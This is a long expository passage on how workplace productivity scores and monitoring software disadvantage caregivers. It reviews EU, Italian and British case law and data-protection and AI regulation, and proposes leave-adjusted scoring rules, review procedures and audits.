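The PUMP for Nursing Mothers Act of 2022 gives most workers break time and a private place to express milk for a year after a birth. A claims handler who takes two half-hour breaks in an eight-hour day has seven hours left to work. If her daily target stays at eight tasks, one for each hour, she would score 88% while working at full speed, and an activity metric would mark her idle for an hour. The Act does not mention quotas, but an employer that disciplined her for the missing task would risk a retaliation claim. She could also ask for a lower target under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, because the EEOC's rule treats lactation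 as a condition related to childbirth.

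## European and British law on absence, care and automated scoring

EU discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex, disability and age, but not caregiving itself. As in the United States, a caregiver whose score is not adjusted for her leave usually has to argue that the score harms women more than men. An employer can defeat this claim of indirect discrimination by showing that its rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

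The insurer's full-month target might fail the last step of this test. The insurer would struggle to show that it needs to count approved leave against the claims handler when it could measure output per available hour instead. An American worker has to propose a better alternative, whereas in Europe the employer must prove that its rule is necessary.

### A performance assessment lost to maternity leave

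Evelyne Thibault worked for a French pension fund that assessed only employees who had been at work for at least six months of the year. A good assessment could bring a 2% pay supplement. In 1983, she was ill three times and then took maternity leave, which left her with about five months at work. She would have reached six months without the maternity leave, but the fund refused to assess her. In *CNAVTS v Evelyne Thibault* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination.

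Direct discrimination generally has no justification defence, so the fund could not defend itself by arguing that it needed six months of evidence. An employer that scores only people with six months of records, and pays bonuses only to people with scores, would risk the same ruling. The judgment entitled Thibault to an assessment but did not guarantee that it would be favourable.

Two months later, in *Mary Brown v Rentokil Ltd* (1998), the Court ruled that an employer could not count pregnancy-related sickness or maternity leave towards the amount of absence that triggers dismissal.

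Neither ruling directly helps a father on parental leave or a daughter looking after her father. The Court treats maternity leave as special because it protects a woman's health and her relationship with her baby after the birth. In a 2020 case about a French collective agreement, it held that the agreement could reserve additional leave for mothers only if the leave protected them from the effects of pregnancy and motherhood.

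### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

The European ruling closest to automated productivity scoring concerns Deliveroo riders in Italy. Until November 2020, they booked the following week's sessions on Mondays. The 15% with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00, when few sessions were left. One part of the score was reliability, which fell if a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. The other was availability on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

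Antonio Prisco, a rider who gave evidence for the unions, estimated that the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, the second 13 to 17 and the third only one or two. He said late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, the move reduced the hours he could book by at least 11 a week.

Three unions sued Deliveroo, and in an order of 31 December 2020 (*Ordinanza*), the Tribunale di Bologna held that the company's ranking of riders was indirectly discriminatory because it treated a rider who missed a session for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo argued that riders could protect their scores by logging in and then refusing every order. But the app accepted a log-in only from inside the delivery zone, so a parent would have had to leave the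 sick child at home.

Deliveroo's own witness said that staff could use a program to simulate attendance when an accident had prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts or when the site had crashed. The court concluded that the company could correct scores and had chosen not to do so for other legitimate absences. Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. It justified the system mainly by asserting that riders were self-employed, which the court found too abstract to show that the rule was necessary.

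The court's formal finding concerns strikers, whom it protected under the ban on discrimination over personal beliefs. It said the same reasoning applied to illness and childcare, but the Italian decree it applied does not list childcare as a protected ground. The ruling therefore gives parents a persuasive argument, but not a precedent that settles their claims. Italy has since strengthened their position by extending its equality code to cover disadvantages at work that result from personal or family care needs.

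*Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernandez Sanchez, 2021) describes the decision as the first by a European court to question an algorithmic management system for workers. Fava, an Italian commentator, reports that the court also ordered Deliveroo to pay damages to the unions. Both writers call the algorithm Frank, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking scores.

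### Carers of disabled children

A station operator on an Italian underground railway asked her employer for permanent morning shifts, from 8:30 to 15:00, because her disabled son had a care programme at a fixed time each afternoon. The company gave her a fixed workplace and preferential hours, but only provisionally, and two Italian courts rejected her claim.

In *Bervidi* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination also protects an employee who is disadvantaged because she provides the care her disabled child needs. The Court had already recognised direct discrimination against such carers in 2008. The new judgment also requires the employer to make reasonable accommodation for the parent, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. American disability law does not give parents a right to such accommodation.

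The Court gave shorter hours and, in some circumstances, a move to another job as examples of accommodation, but it did not discuss targets. A proportionate reduction in targets seems a natural extension of the ruling, because shortening a parent's hours would make little sense if she still had to meet a full-time target. A parent who works full hours but more slowly would have a harder case, because a lower target would then reduce the employer's output. The Court left the Italian courts to decide whether permanent morning shifts would have been too great a burden on the employer.

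It is also unclear how far *Bervidi* protects caregivers who are not parents. The Court relied on the rights of disabled people, which would support a claim by someone caring for a disabled spouse, but also on the rights of children, which would not. It declined to define "caregiver" because the Italian court had not explained why it needed a definition. The claims handler would have a further problem if her father recovered quickly, because disability in EU law means a long-term impairment. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Bervidi*, a commentary on the case, criticises the Court for overlooking how important accommodations are to the whole family, whichever member receives them.

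### A British nurse who could not work weekends

British law uses almost the same test. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer must show that a rule which disadvantages women is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The tribunal itself weighs the employer's needs against the harm, so showing that a reasonable employer might have thought the rule justified is not enough.

Gemma Dobson was a community nurse in Cumbria with three children, two of them disabled. From 2008, she worked 15 hours a week, always on Wednesdays and Thursdays, when her mother-in-law could look after the children. In 2016, her employer, an NHS trust, asked her to work an occasional weekend, no more than once a month. She refused, and the trust dismissed her in 2017.

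An employment tribunal rejected her claim because she had produced no evidence that the rule disadvantaged women. It compared her only with her own team of nine women and one man, all of whom could comply except her. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that decision in 2021. Its judgment, published on BAILII, requires tribunals to accept without proof that women bear more of the childcare burden and that this can limit the hours they work. The appeal tribunal also held that she should have been compared with all the community nurses to whom the rule applied.

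This removes some of the difficulty that American workers have with statistical evidence, but it does not make every rule about hours suspect. The appeal tribunal noted that a requirement to work any seven hours between 8am and 6pm might even suit parents. A caregiver challenging a score would still have to explain how the score turns the unequal division of childcare into a disadvantage. That is easy if the score counts online status after 5pm, but harder if it counts claims closed at any time of day.

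Dobson established that the rule disadvantaged women as a group, but she still lost her case. The original tribunal reconsidered it and found the rule justified, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld that decision in *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2026). The trust had to provide care around the clock, and higher-grade nurses were covering weekends at greater cost. The tribunal found that Dobson could have worked some weekends with difficulty, and noted that she had suggested no alternative. The trust had no figures on how many of its 278 nurses at her grade worked fixed days, but the appeal tribunal did not require it to have collected them.

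An insurer could not rely on the same argument to defend an unadjusted target. If Dobson didn't work weekends, somebody else had to visit the patients, whereas dividing the claims handler's 128 tasks by 128 hours instead of 160 doesn't change how much work gets done. An employer that scores people on evening availability would have a better defence if customers need someone then.

### A score that compensated too much

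Employers can also break the law by overcorrecting. A clear example is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Eversheds Legal Services Ltd v. De Belin* (2011). In September 2008, the law firm Eversheds decided to make one of two associates in a Leeds property team redundant. It scored the two, John De Belin and Ms Reinholz, on several criteria, including "lock up", the average time between doing a piece of work and receiving the client's payment.

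An average of more than 161 days earned 0.5 points, and one below 141 days earned the maximum of 2. On the measurement date, 31 July 2008, De Belin's average was 238 days, so he received 0.5. Reinholz had been on maternity leave since February and had no files to measure, so Eversheds gave her 2 points, as it did for anyone absent on maternity leave or sabbatical. Her total was 27.5 points and his was 27, so he lost his job.

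De Belin had protested during the consultation and suggested other ways of scoring her. His lawyer proposed more at the appeal. The table shows how several of these methods would have changed the totals.

| Lock-up scoring method | De Belin | Reinholz | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for Reinholz, actual score for De Belin | 27.0 | 27.5 | De Belin |
| 1 point for each | 27.5 | 26.5 | Reinholz |
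| Leave lock-up out | 26.5 | 25.5 | Reinholz |
| Give Reinholz the average of the others in the pool (here, De Belin's score) | 27.0 | 26.0 | Reinholz |
| Measure both before her leave | At least 27.0 | 26.0 | Reinholz |

De Belin was one point ahead on the other criteria combined. Reinholz could overtake him only with the maximum score, since 1.5 points would have produced a tie.

Eversheds argued that the law required it to give Reinholz 2 points because she might have improved enough to earn them if she had stayed at work. Any lower score, it said, could have disadvantaged her because of her leave, which would have been discrimination.

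The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that an employer may have to treat a woman on maternity leave more favourably than her colleagues, but only as far as reasonably necessary to remove the disadvantage. It cited *Thibault* to show the limit. Eversheds' logic would have entitled Thibault to the pay rise itself, because she might have earned it.

The tribunal would have preferred to measure both associates as of Reinholz's last day at work. The purpose was to assess how good they were at getting clients to pay, and an earlier date would have worked just as well. At the end of 2007, shortly before her leave, her average was 260 days, which would have earned 0.5 points. Using that actual result would have prevented her male colleague from losing his job because of the invented score she was given.

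De Belin therefore won his claims for sex discrimination and unfair dismissal. The original tribunal had awarded him £123,053, but the appeal tribunal sent the amount back for reconsideration because he might have lost his job anyway. Nine months after he left, Eversheds made two of the five associates in Reinholz's new team redundant, including her.

The judgment gives employers more freedom when an adjustment does not directly disadvantage a colleague. An insurer that pays a bonus to everyone above 95% can be fairly generous to someone returning from maternity leave, but one that dismisses the lowest-ranked person needs to be much more precise. The earlier-date method would understate a woman's ability if pregnancy-related illness had already slowed her down in her last months at work, though that problem did not arise in this case.

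### EU rules on the software

A caregiver's general right to see how software scored her comes mainly from data-protection law, not from any of these cases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a worker can ask for a copy of her personal data, including activity logs and scores. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as an automatic dismissal. Where such decisions are allowed, the worker can usually give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

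These limits can still apply when a manager signs off on a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, calculating a productivity score may also count as an automated decision if managers almost always follow the score. In 2025, the Court added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

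The GDPR is less useful for changing the score. The claims handler could have a log corrected if it left out tasks she had finished. But 128 is 80% of 160, so she would need discrimination or leave law to argue that 160 was the wrong target. She can claim compensation under the GDPR only for damage caused by a breach of its rules.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for bias. Employers will have to tell workers about the system, assign competent people to oversee it and make sure the data they feed into it are relevant. A worker will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously harms her. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments proposed in 2025 and agreed in 2026 move the date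 to 2 December 2027.

The AI Act will not give her an adjusted score or compensation. Like the Illinois law, it probably does not cover a fixed formula such as claims closed divided by target. However, since February 2025 it has banned most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices.

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms. It requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each counts, which Deliveroo did not do in Bologna. A rider can ask a human to review a decision. If the decision infringed the rider's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive would not help the claims handler, who works for an ordinary insurer.

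Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is too soon to say how many have fully complied. Delay matters because a rider generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Some national rules already cover employers other than platforms. Since 2021, Spanish law has required all employers to tell works councils about the algorithms that affect working conditions.

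The Work-Life Balance Directive regulates leave rather than software, but it may do more to change a caregiver's productivity target. It gives workers four months of parental leave and at least five days of carers' leave a year for a close relative or household member with a serious medical need. The claims handler's four days of leave could fit within those five days. Member states must prohibit employers from treating workers less favourably for taking either kind of leave.

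It is an open question whether an unadjusted target breaks that rule. The insurer would say that it gave everyone the same target. The claims handler would reply that it expected the same work from her in fewer hours, and that her hours were shorter because she had used a legal right. American courts have reasoned this way about family leave. In *Thibault*, the Court said that the aim was "substantive, not formal, equality", which supports her argument.

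| EU rule | Information | Human review | Adjusted score | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Her data, and an explanation of some automated decisions | For significant decisions made by software alone | Only corrections to inaccurate data | For damage caused by a breach |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice, and an explanation of some decisions | The employer must provide oversight, but she has no right to a new decision | No | No |
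| Platform Work Directive | Main factors and their importance | Yes | If the decision infringed her rights | If correction is impossible |
| Work-Life Balance Directive | Reasons for a dismissal she links to leave, or for refusing flexible hours | No | Arguably, after protected leave | Depends on national law |

Workers who permanently reduce their hours have a clearer argument under EU law on part-time work, which requires equal treatment, in proportion to hours where appropriate. In 2023, the Court of Justice considered the case of a part-time pilot at Lufthansa CityLine who had to fly as many hours as full-time colleagues before earning extra pay. It held that the identical threshold treated him less favourably, so the airline needed an objective justification. A caregiver who works four days a week could make the same argument about a bonus that requires 160 tasks from everyone.

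### Britain's current rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed employers to let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell the worker about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. These safeguards do not apply if a manager was meaningfully involved in the decision, but the worker can still request her data and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of data protection law.

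The EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive are not part of British law, and Britain has no close equivalent of either. A British worker who wants her score adjusted therefore has to rely mainly on the Equality Act. If she wins, a tribunal can award compensation for lost earnings and injury to feelings, and can recommend that the employer change its practice. If the discrimination was indirect and unintentional, the tribunal must consider non-monetary remedies, such as a recommendation, before awarding compensation.

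*Bervidi* does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. British employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but need not make them for workers who care for disabled people. Since 2024, however, the Equality Act has allowed claims by people who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as a protected group without belonging to it. A father who does most of the childcare could use this to challenge a score that disadvantages both him and women because of childcare.

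Employees in Britain can also take up to a week of unpaid carer's leave a year, from their first day in a job. Their employer must not subject them to a detriment for taking it. Losing a bonus because a target wasn't adjusted for the leave could count as a detriment, but the employee would have to show that the leave was the reason, and the employer would blame the missed target. Part-time workers have a separate right to be treated in proportion to their hours, unless the employer can justify a difference.

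## Designing scores that do not penalise care

No single change to a productivity score prevents every care-related drop. Lowering targets during leave doesn't help a parent whom the software marks as idle, and someone held to a full-month target despite taking leave can still miss it even if the software records finished work better. An employer therefore has several separate choices to make, starting with whether it needs to score each person at all.

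### Individual scores or team scores

In November 2020, privacy researchers criticised Productivity Score, a feature of Microsoft's office software. Wolfie Christl of the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs objected that managers could see on how many days a particular employee had sent emails or used chat, according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*. About a week later, Microsoft removed user names from the feature (Microsoft, 2020). Five of the score's eight categories, including communication and meetings, would now show figures only for the whole organisation. The other three, which cover devices, apps and networks, had never shown names.

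Removing individual scores stops managers from using them against caregivers. But employers lost little from the change, because Microsoft described the tool as a measure of how widely an organisation had adopted Microsoft's software. An insurer that pays individual bonuses would have to judge its claims handlers in some other way, and the experiments on managers suggest that this may disadvantage mothers.

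Scoring teams instead of individuals is a compromise. If the claims handler belongs to a team of ten with a combined target of 1,600 tasks, her 32 hours of leave lower the team's score by 2 percentage points, compared with 20 points for an individual score. In a team of two, the drop is 10 points, and her colleague will know that her leave caused it.

### Counting output instead of activity

A team score can still measure the wrong thing, such as productive hours instead of whether the team finished its work. ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, offers a measure that divides a group's productive hours per day by a goal. In the company's example, a marketing team averages 5.5 hours against a goal of 6.5 and reaches 85%.

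Counting finished work gives caregivers full credit for what they do in short stretches or away from the keyboard. It doesn't help those who finish less because of interruptions.

This improvement costs the insurer money because someone must define a finished file, give more weight to difficult ones and check quality, or people will rush. Even then, a count can leave out the circumstances of the work. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an interview study of warehouse workers, one man complained that his metrics made no allowance for switching between tasks or for emergencies.

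### A target that falls with leave

The rule below lowers the target in proportion to approved leave. It uses the insurer's rate of one task an hour.

```
MIN_HOURS = 120
TASKS_PER_HOUR = 1

for each worker, at the end of each month:
    available = carried_hours + scheduled_hours - approved_leave_hours
    finished  = carried_tasks + tasks_finished    # at any time of day

    if available < MIN_HOURS:
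        score = none                              # not zero, not last place
        carried_hours = available
        carried_tasks = finished
    else:
        score = finished / (available * TASKS_PER_HOUR)
        carried_hours = 0
        carried_tasks = 0
```

The claims handler again scores 100%. Scheduled hours come from her current contract, so moving to four days a week also lowers her target.

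The minimum matters because a score based on very few hours is mostly luck. Suppose a worker's true rate is 100%, and her completed tasks follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. The table shows how often her score would fall below the insurer's 85% warning line by chance.

| Available hours in the period | Chance of scoring below 85% |
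|---|---|
| 16 | 27% |
| 40 | 15% |
| 80 | 8% |
| 120 | 4% |
| 160 | 2% |

With a minimum of 120 hours, fewer than one in twenty such workers would get an undeserved warning. Real tasks may vary more or less than this estimate assumes, so an employer should set the minimum from its own records. Someone who is available for only 60 hours in March gets no score that month, and the software adds her March hours and tasks to April's.

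The worker must not lose a bonus because her score is missing. The insurer could pay the bonus later, backdated, once she has worked enough hours to be scored, or it could use her last reliable score. It should not give her an invented maximum score. In the De Belin case, an employer did this for a woman and her male colleague lost his job as a result.

The insurer also needs a policy on work done during leave. If the claims handler works 8 of her 32 leave hours and finishes 8 more tasks, her score becomes 136 ÷ 128, or 106%. That would reward people for working through their leave and pressure others to do the same. The fairest correction is to give her the 8 hours of leave back, which raises her available hours to 136 and returns her score to 100%.

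This adjustment deals with absence and reduced hours, but not with missing records or slower work.

### What current products do with leave

Some monitoring products can already exclude leave, though less precisely than this rule. ActivTrak (2025) announced in December that its averages would leave out approved time off for customers who connect their personnel records. Without that connection, a day off on which someone works a few hours can count as a full working day. Glickman's post on the company's site, *How to Connect ActivTrak to Your Human Resources Information System (HRIS)*, describes an average falling from 8 productive hours a day to 6.5. Three eight-hour days and one two-hour day would produce that result.

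Prodoscore looks for paid time off in the employee's calendar and lets a manager add days that the calendar missed (*Manually Mark PTO*). In Ambition's scoring tool for sales teams, somebody has to enter each absence by hand (*How do I mark an employee out of office?*).

| Product | Source of leave data | Treatment of leave | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak | Personnel system, through a paid add-on | Drops any day with approved leave from averages | An hour of leave removes the whole day |
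| Prodoscore | Calendar or manager | Days off don't count against the score | No half days; managers can't correct dates over 30 days old themselves |
| Ambition | Manual entry | Can exclude absent staff from competitions | Leaderboards still show absent staff who contribute data |

Dropping whole days works well for a week's holiday but badly for some caregivers. If the claims handler took two hours of leave every afternoon to help her father, ActivTrak's rule would exclude all her working days and leave nothing to average. An employer would need to subtract only her hours of leave instead of whole days.

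Product documentation shows what software can do, not how many employers use it. ActivTrak sells the leave connection separately, so a customer who doesn't buy it may keep the less accurate averages.

### Pausing rankings during and after leave

Adjusting a score for leave corrects for the month of absence, but in some jobs results also suffer after the worker returns. The drug company Alcon, for example, could have kept its sales representative out of the national ranking for a period after her maternity leave to give her time to rebuild her sales. A sensible pause would last about as long as it typically takes to complete a sale or case, which might be a few days for insurance claims and several months for hospital equipment.

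A pause in evaluation also breaks the cycle in which a low-ranked worker gets awkward files that keep her rank low. It does little for a worker whose parent will need care for years, since an employer can't suspend evaluation indefinitely.

Pausing the claims handler's score can harm colleagues, because taking the handler out of the ranking may push somebody else into last place. A fixed pass mark avoids this, because one person's leave doesn't affect anyone else's result. The pause also has to protect the worker's rewards, because someone outside the ranking can't win a top-five bonus unless the employer uses an earlier score.

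### Longer periods and the tenure clock

Scoring people over a quarter or a year reduces the effect of a short crisis. It does not do the same for care that continues all year, and it gives managers slower feedback. An employer can also give a particular worker more time. American universities have done this for decades, and their experience is the best evidence on how it can go wrong.

An assistant professor usually has six or seven years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and has to leave if the university refuses it. Many universities extend this period by a year when a child arrives. Early policies often covered only mothers, but most now cover both parents. Parents don't have to take time off to get the extension, and in theory the university expects no research during the extra year.

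In *Equal but Inequitable*, Antecol, Bedard and Stearns (2018) studied everyone hired as an assistant professor at the top 50 American economics departments between 1980 and 2005. They collected the dates of each university's policies, professors' names from old course catalogues, and publications and job histories from CVs. This let them compare men and women hired before and after the same university opened its policy to both parents.

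After the change, men were 17 percentage points more likely to get tenure in their first job and women were 19 points less likely, according to *Equal opportunities?* (2018), an American Economic Association interview with Bedard. In an earlier draft by Antecol, Bedard and Stearns (2016), which covered slightly fewer years of hires, the estimates were 19 and 22 points.

The draft uses a simple model to explain how giving everyone extra time can help men more than women. A professor has one paper and can send it to a top journal or a regular one. In the numerical example, a regular journal has a 40% chance of accepting it and a top journal 10%, but a regular publication is worth only a fifth as much. In the year a child is born, a father's chance at a top journal falls to 7% and a mother's to 3%. If the first attempt fails, the extra year allows a second at the normal 10%. The table gives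 the expected value of each strategy, counting a top publication as 1.

| Strategy | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| No extra year: top journal | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| No extra year: regular journal | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Extra year: top journal twice | 0.163 | 0.127 |
| Extra year: regular journal twice | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Both parents choose regular journals without the extra year. When they get it, the father switches to top journals, where he has a 16% chance of publishing, while the mother still does slightly better with regular ones. She is better off than without the extra year, unless the department responds to the increase in top publications by raising its standard for everyone. After the change, men published more in the top five economics journals and women did not, which fits this explanation.

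The researchers couldn't see who had children, so they estimated the effect on everyone hired under a policy, including people who never used it. The policies did not reduce either sex's chance of eventually getting tenure somewhere, so women may have lost jobs at leading departments more often than they lost academic careers. Bedard was reluctant to recommend a return to mother-only policies, partly because the study covers a single discipline.

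Other evidence is more favourable to extensions. *Is the Clock Still Ticking?* (Manchester, Leslie and Kramer, 2013) used the personnel records of one large research university. Professors who stopped their tenure clock for family reasons had higher promotion rates than those who didn't. But they were paid less afterwards, and differences in their publications did not explain the gap. The university required professors to make the request within a year of the birth or other event, so they couldn't delay asking until they knew whether they were short of papers.

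The most direct challenge comes from *Challenging the Specter of Motherhood in Academia* (Gonsalves, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a talk on 400 American universities that adopted extensions between 1994 and 2016. It concludes that fears of an unfair benefit to men "may be unfounded", and that automatic extensions open to both parents seem to help women of all races and non-white men most. The abstract doesn't state the size of these effects. Both studies could be right, because elite economics departments, which are preoccupied with five journals, may be unusual.

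Tenure-clock extensions have drawbacks even for people who need them. *Extended time, elevated expectations* (Holland, Maisel and colleagues, 2024), an opinion article, estimates that delaying a $10,000 raise by one year could cost about $50,000 over a 30-year career. Some universities avoid this by backdating the raise. Declining an extension can be risky too. The University of Texas at Austin judged a professor who had turned down a second maternity extension by the higher standard for "early" tenure and denied her promotion. She later won $3 million for pregnancy discrimination.

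When an employer designs a score, it matters whether the score gives caregivers extra time or divides their output by the time they had available. With extra time, a father who works through his additional year can present seven years of papers as if they were six. Dividing by available hours removes that advantage, provided that the employer counts the hours he worked during leave as available. Evaluators also have to know the rule. Antecol and colleagues cite a small survey in which 37% of tenure committee members did not know what instructions they had about stopped tenure clocks.

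### Ignoring the hour of work

The claims handler who stops at three and resumes at nine needs a score that counts a file the same whether it is finished before three or after nine. The simplest way to do this is to leave the time of day out of the formula, as the rule above does.

ActivTrak's new averages exclude activity on days outside a worker's schedule, so a parent who catches up on Saturday gets no credit for it. However, counting weekend activity can make overwork look like good performance. An output target based on scheduled hours is a better safeguard against overwork than the exclusion, because workers who have met the target have no reason to work more hours than their contract requires.

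Where timing matters, as in weekend nursing, the employer can measure cover or response times separately, and only on shifts that require someone to be present. It should also keep penalties for small lapses proportionate. The warehouse worker in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* said he could lose a full hour on his record for clocking out one minute late.

### Human review before a sanction

A manager who reviews a low score before issuing a warning can catch what the score misses, such as leave that someone forgot to enter or files that a colleague closed. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of Indian gig workers, recommends plain-language metrics, reasons that workers can act on and timely human review. These recommendations concern platform design and do not come from a trial of human review.

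Review protects people only if the reviewer has evidence and the power to change the outcome. In the warehouse study, workers had to persuade a manager to correct an error, and one said that "sometimes they'll believe you". The insurer could improve on this by showing the reviewer the worker's available hours and a sample of finished files, and requiring a written reason for any sanction. If it flags 50 scores a month and each review takes half an hour, managers would spend 25 hours a month on reviews.

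Managers can also add bias. They have penalised mothers more than fathers for the same drop in productivity. But an explanation can sometimes help. In *Disparate Impact?* (Rivera, Weisshaar and Tilcsik, 2024), 602 full professors of biology and the physical sciences each judged the same borderline tenure case. Some also read a statement that the pandemic had closed the candidate's laboratory, or one that it had closed the nursery that looked after the candidate's two children. Both statements described the same loss of research time.

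On a scale from 1 (definitely do not promote) to 6 (definitely promote), the average recommendation was 4.54 with no statement, 4.73 with the laboratory statement and 4.87 with the childcare statement. The childcare statement helped women and men by similar amounts. This contradicted a common fear that mentioning childcare would hurt candidates, which had led the University of Texas at Austin to advise them not to mention it.

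The professors' comments suggest why there was no penalty. They saw the closures as legitimate, outside the candidate's control and already over. A manager might be less generous to a worker whose father has dementia, which will continue after the review. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the result may not extend to ongoing disruptions.

### Assessment relative to opportunity

Research funders have tried to build this kind of judgement into formal policy. In its *Relative to Opportunity Policy* (2024), Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) asks reviewers to judge whether an applicant's record is "commensurate with the opportunities available to them". The policy separates career disruptions from other circumstances that affect productivity. Kelso (2023), then the council's chief executive, defined a disruption as at least 90 days of continuous full-time or part-time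 absence because of pregnancy, illness or caring responsibilities.

Having reviewers judge each career disruption individually can account for effects that a leave formula misses, including several years of interrupted work, but it is much less predictable. Campus Morning Mail's *Risks for med researchers in revealing career disruption* reports that Adrian Barnett and colleagues surveyed research applicants and concluded that whether mentioning a disruption helped would depend on the reviewer. They suggest, among other things, having independent panels of health professionals assess the disruptions.

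The policy has also worked poorly for circumstances that don't end. In 2021, Justin Yerbury, a professor with motor neurone disease, brought a legal challenge because he considered the system unfair to applicants with permanent disabilities. InSight+ (2026) reports that the council later revised the policy, but still raises concerns about medical privacy because many of the reviewers who read these accounts have no medical training.

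### Objections to adjusting scores

Colleagues have the strongest complaint, because the claims handler's 32 missing tasks still need doing. If the insurer lowers her target but not the team's, her nine teammates have to do about 3.6 more each. In a team of two, the other person would have to do all 32. An employer should therefore lower the team's target as well, or pay for overtime or temporary help. It can also separate the performance review from the bonus. A worker who reaches 100% in 80% of the usual hours could pass her review and receive 80% of a bonus meant to reward total output, while a colleague who did extra work earns more.

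Some people will game any adjustment. A worker could book leave and work through it, or take leave only when the hardest files arrive. Counting leave hours worked as working time deals with the first problem, and weighting files by difficulty deals with most of the second. Workers also give up pay or holiday when they take leave, which limits the temptation. Tenure extensions were easier to exploit because they gave people more time without requiring them to stop work.

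The leave-adjusted rule strengthens the incentive to work when someone is at her desk. One more task adds 0.8 points to the claims handler's score when her target is 128, compared with 0.6 when it is 160. The rule also gives her less reason to avoid taking leave, but its purpose is to protect leave. Employers who worry that lower targets weaken the incentive to work have more reason for concern when they excuse slow work without an end date, because the worker then gains little by recovering her speed.

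The loss of privacy depends on the method. A formula needs only the number of approved hours off, not the reason for them. Real products can reveal more. ActivTrak, for example, shows time off on managers' dashboards, with types that include vacation and sick leave. Written explanations expose far more, and telling an employer about children has disadvantaged mothers in several experiments. An employer can reduce the risk by having the personnel department calculate available hours and send the manager only the adjusted target.

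### Workers who are interrupted but never absent

Suppose the claims handler takes no leave in a month when her father is staying with her. She is available for all 160 hours, but he interrupts her so often that she completes only 140 tasks. Her score is 88% with or without the leave adjustment, because there is no leave to subtract.

This is common because care continues long after most leave ends. *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure* (Li, 2026) followed 12,629 scientists at American universities and research institutions. More than half worked in areas where childcare places met less than a third of estimated demand. Working in such an area was not associated with a change in fathers' rate of reaching tenure, but the association for mothers was 27% less favourable than for fathers.

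Mothers in these areas also worked about 5% fewer hours relative to fathers, but the tenure gap remained when Li controlled for hours. Dividing a score by hours worked would probably have corrected only part of the problem. Interruptions, lost sleep and work at odd times could explain the rest, but the survey didn't measure them, and the study can't establish that the lack of childcare caused the gap.

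The insurer could help in three ways, though none is a simple correction. It could let the claims handler record 20 hours of interruptions as leave, perhaps unpaid, which would make her score 140 ÷ 140, or 100%. It could give her fewer batches of near-identical claims, since on Mechanical Turk interruptions seemed to slow repetitive work the most. Or it could agree a target of 140 with her for three months and then review it, but she would have to tell someone about her father.

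She was available for 160 hours and produced less than usual, so a lower target would not correct a measurement error, as an adjustment for leave does. The insurer would be choosing to absorb some of the output lost to her caregiving. It would also have to decide how much to absorb, and the Australian funder's experience shows how hard that is. Lisa Grech, a researcher, could not claim a career disruption because she had not taken 90 continuous days of leave. She could describe her circumstances in her application, but the guidelines did not tell reviewers how to adjust for them.

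## Auditing a score for effects on caregivers

An employer that adjusts its scores for leave still needs to check whether caregivers score lower than their colleagues, and why. An audit compares scores across groups of workers. Personnel files usually record a worker's sex and age, but few employers know which of their staff are caregivers.

*The Caring Company* (Fuller and Raman 2019), a Harvard Business School report, found that 52% of the American employers surveyed did not track their employees' caregiving. Many of these employers saw no need to, and others cited privacy or a lack of resources. More recently, a third of the human resources staff surveyed for *The Caregiving Imperative*, from the American human resources association SHRM, were unfamiliar with their workforce's caregiving needs.

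### Finding out who is a caregiver

The most direct way to identify caregivers is a voluntary survey, but the result depends heavily on the wording. In Fuller and Raman's survey, 73% of employees said they had some caregiving responsibility. A definition that broad leaves an auditor with few non-caregivers for comparison. A survey is more useful if it asks whom employees look after, for how many hours a week and since when.

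Some caregivers will not answer truthfully when asked about their caregiving. In SHRM's *Care and Careers*, a survey of 3,042 working caregivers, 32% had not told their employer that they were caregivers, and 20% said they had been treated poorly at work because of their caregiving.

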